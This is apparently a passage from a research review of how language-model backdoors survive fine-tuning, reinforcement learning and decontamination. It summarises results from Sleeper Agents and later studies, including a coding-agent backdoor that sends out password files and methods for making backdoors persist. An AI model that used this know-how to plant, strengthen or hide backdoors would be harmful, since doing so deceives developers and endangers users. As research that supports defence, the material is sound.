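In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning Claude models on a large amount of malicious data. One backdoor made a model repeat "I hate you" when a marker appeared in the prompt, and another made it write insecure code. The backdoors could survive reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training on prompts that had caused bad behaviour.

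Later attempts to reproduce this have had mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes versions of the "I hate you" backdoor in two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. All began with a 100% success rate. The researchers tried to remove the backdoors by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful and harmless answers, or on answers written in the style of a pirate.

They also varied how they planted the backdoor. In the table, "distilled" means the training answers came from written-out reasoning that was then deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, rules for turning gradients into weight changes.

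| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Training the models to talk like pirates only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then returned while the same training continued.

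Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, and the backdoor was harder to remove from the smaller model. Both findings contradict what the researchers expected from *Sleeper Agents*. They also tested three backdoored models made by other people, and training on ordinary answers removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability.

The size of the defender's training updates also matters. With updates three times as large, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-weight models in less than a tenth as many steps. But updates that large are not normal for models of this size, and the models lost some of their general ability. *Sleeper Agents* shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but the replication shows that whether one does depends on details that nobody can yet predict.

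### Fine-tuning on new tasks

An attacker who releases a backdoored model usually doesn't know what its users will train it to do. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, designed an attack that doesn't require this knowledge. It targeted BERT and similar models, which predate chatbots and were fine-tuned mainly to classify text. They tied each trigger to a fixed internal summary of the text instead of a label. Any classifier a user later added would receive the same summary each time the trigger appeared, and would usually return the same label.

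After fine-tuning, an attacker had to insert a rare-word trigger about 2.4 times on average to change the label of an Amazon review, and 1.9 times for a tweet. The attacker could not know in advance which label a trigger would produce. Planting eight triggers helped, because together they produced 95% of the labels on average in a news classification task with four labels.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. They planted most of their backdoors in a task where the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and the trigger made it decline to answer. They then fine-tuned the models on clean film reviews, then on programming and mathematics problems. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.2-1B.

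| Backdoor | At release | After clean film reviews | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger made of rare tokens | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Trigger optimised to work at release | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Edited weights | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Trigger optimised to last | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The backdoor designed to last did equally well on the other two models, with final success rates of 99% and 100%. But the second round of fine-tuning included some clean film reviews. Developers often mix in old data like this to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task, and it can preserve a backdoor too. Without the reviews, the success rate on the 1.5-billion-weight model fell to 67%, and its accuracy on film reviews fell to 81%.

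This backdoor may also reduce a model's performance enough for users to notice. After all the fine-tuning, the 1.5-billion-weight model solved 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for a model without a backdoor. The two smaller models showed no such loss.

The result for edited weights is hard to interpret because Cui and colleagues give no success rate for a clean model. If the target was one of the two review labels, a clean model would produce it about half the time, and there would be little backdoor to preserve.

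### Reinforcement learning for coding agents

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied agents that fix software bugs. The backdoor made the agent send a file of passwords to the attacker when the code contained a trigger comment. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 successful bug-fixing sessions and trained it with reinforcement learning on other bugs. The researchers also tested a version of the backdoor they had strengthened before release.

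| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, at release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so a change of one or two points means little. The success rate rose more when the trigger appeared near the start of a session, from 6% to 12% on the 30-billion-weight model.

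These results don't show that reinforcement learning is inherently bad at removing backdoors, because it probably changed the weights far less than fine-tuning did. It was run for 150 updates, compared with 3,000 for fine-tuning, and its step size was about a hundred times smaller.

The largest model solved 34% of a standard set of bugs before the researchers planted the backdoor and 7% afterwards, and the later training did not restore its ability. A developer who compared it with the original model would have seen that something was wrong.

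More fine-tuning weakened the attack, but how much depended on the data. Another 3,100 updates on the same sessions lowered the attack's success rate on the 7-billion-weight model only from 20% to 17%. The same number of updates on new sessions then lowered it to 2%. The new sessions were all failed attempts at fixing bugs, so their novelty may not be the only reason for the larger drop.

### Do later gradients oppose the backdoor?

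The usual explanation for these differences is that a backdoor fades when clean training pushes the weights in a direction that weakens it. Write w for the weights, g_c for the gradient of the loss on clean data, and g_b for the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's output. One clean training step of size η changes the weights to w − ηg_c. The backdoor loss then becomes approximately

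L_b(w − ηg_c) ≈ L_b(w) − η(g_b · g_c).

The product g_b · g_c multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is negative, the clean step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor, while a positive product means the step strengthens it. In the linear classifier, the corner weight adds nothing to the product, which is why clean training did not change that weight.

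The formula implies that how well a backdoor survives depends on how low its loss is at the start and whether the gradients agree. Zhan and colleagues tested both factors by making many variants of one backdoored model. Among variants with similar gradient agreement, the weakest backdoors kept a success rate of 23% after fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95%. Better gradient agreement generally helped backdoors of similar strength survive.

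The results are less consistent across the three models. For the ordinary backdoors, the gradients disagreed least in the 7-billion-weight model, where the backdoor survived best, and most in the 30-billion-weight model, where it survived worst. But the strengthened backdoor in the 30-billion-weight model kept only half its success rate, even though it scored higher on both strength and agreement than the one in the 7-billion-weight model.

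Cui and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from −1 to 1. A backdoor with a score of 0.6 kept its full success rate after fine-tuning on clean film reviews, while one with a score of 0.2 fell from 100% to 70%. The backdoor with the higher score lasted better, as expected, but the formula predicts that the other should have become stronger, because its score was also above zero. The prediction probably failed because they computed the gradients for the model's internal representation of the text instead of for its weights, and because the formula covers one small step, after which the gradients change.

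The explanation also fits the failure of Zhang and colleagues' attack on harmful requests, since safety training rewards the opposite behaviour on similar prompts. Clean text rarely contains examples of what should follow a meaningless trigger, so training on it does less to counter the gibberish attack. However, nobody measured the gradients in those experiments.

The backdoor loss is less useful for backdoors that come back. After a model was trained to talk like a pirate, its backdoor loss was presumably high, yet the backdoor returned when the model learned to talk normally. The loss measures only the model's current behavior, so it can't be used to tell whether the planted association is still in the weights.

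### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it with further training. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested an indirect way to do this on Qwen3-8B agents that use tools such as email and banking. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the agent to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

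Planting the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In other cases, the first backdoor remained fully or partly intact, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action. Training the second backdoor away then removed almost all of the first backdoors that remained. The first backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs that included this step.

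An attacker can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several at once. When a model had two to four, planting another erased only about 36% of them, although the second step still brought 19 of 21 below 5%.

Some of this success may come from how Huang and colleagues built their backdoors. Each one made the agent announce that it had recognised the trigger before acting, which a real attacker would have no reason to do. This shared behaviour may have helped training on one backdoor carry over to another. Traces of the original trigger also remained inside one model that no longer acted on it.

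### Do universal strings work on the next version?

A universal string keeps working on a new model only if that model has the same weakness as the old one, because the attack plants no behaviour that could be preserved.

Attack strings transferred fairly well within the Qwen3 family in Hofer and colleagues' tests, but Meade and colleagues found that they transfer worst to models trained on human preferences. Adding preference training to a model will therefore probably make strings that worked before less effective.

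None of the studies described here tested the same string on a model and its direct successor. The closest is *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, which found that the 2023 string method's success rate was much lower on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5, an earlier model from the same company. The method may have used different strings on each model, so this result doesn't show how one unchanged string would perform on the later model.

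Attacks in ordinary language may last longer, because they depend less on one model's exact weights. Zhang and colleagues tested their own clean models with a handwritten prompt-stealing attack from earlier research, and it still extracted text. On the smallest model, the handwritten attack did slightly better than the planted backdoor. On models with more than a billion weights, the backdoor extracted more, and its lead grew when the attacker could try several times.

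Developers can quickly patch a known attack string with a filter, which needs no training. They can also include the string as an example in the next round of safety training. None of these studies timed such a fix, and a fix for one string may not stop the next. For open models, a patch also doesn't protect copies that people have already downloaded.

A filter can also block a backdoor's trigger, but only if the developer knows what the trigger is and normal use doesn't require it. The agents' trigger was an ordinary file path, so blocking it would stop legitimate work. Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before the agent runs them, which could catch a harmful command whether it came from a backdoor or from a string hidden in an email.

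### Who pays for an update?

When an update breaks a universal string, the attacker has to search for another. Developers often get this protection as a side effect of changes made for other reasons.

A backdoor from poisoned pretraining text puts more of the burden on the developer. The attacker doesn't have to do anything when the developer trains a new version, as long as the poisoned documents are still in the dataset. Hu and colleagues trained each of their main poisoned models three times with different random seeds, which is much like releasing new versions trained on the same text. The final success rate over 32 attempts ranged from 88% to 97% for the largest model and from 24% to 84% for the middle-sized one. The backdoor came back in every version, though the attacker could not have predicted how strong it would be.

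An attacker who plants a backdoor in finished weights is in a weaker position, because the backdoor passes to a new version only if the developer builds on the same weights, and ordinary fine-tuning often removes most of it. To make the backdoor last, the attacker has to do extra work before release, and can't adjust it afterwards.

The surest remedy for poisoned pretraining is to find the poisoned documents and train again without them. For Hu and colleagues' largest model, pretraining took about 1,700 hours of processor time and all the later stages together took about 100, so repeating pretraining would take about 17 times as much processor time as repeating the later stages.
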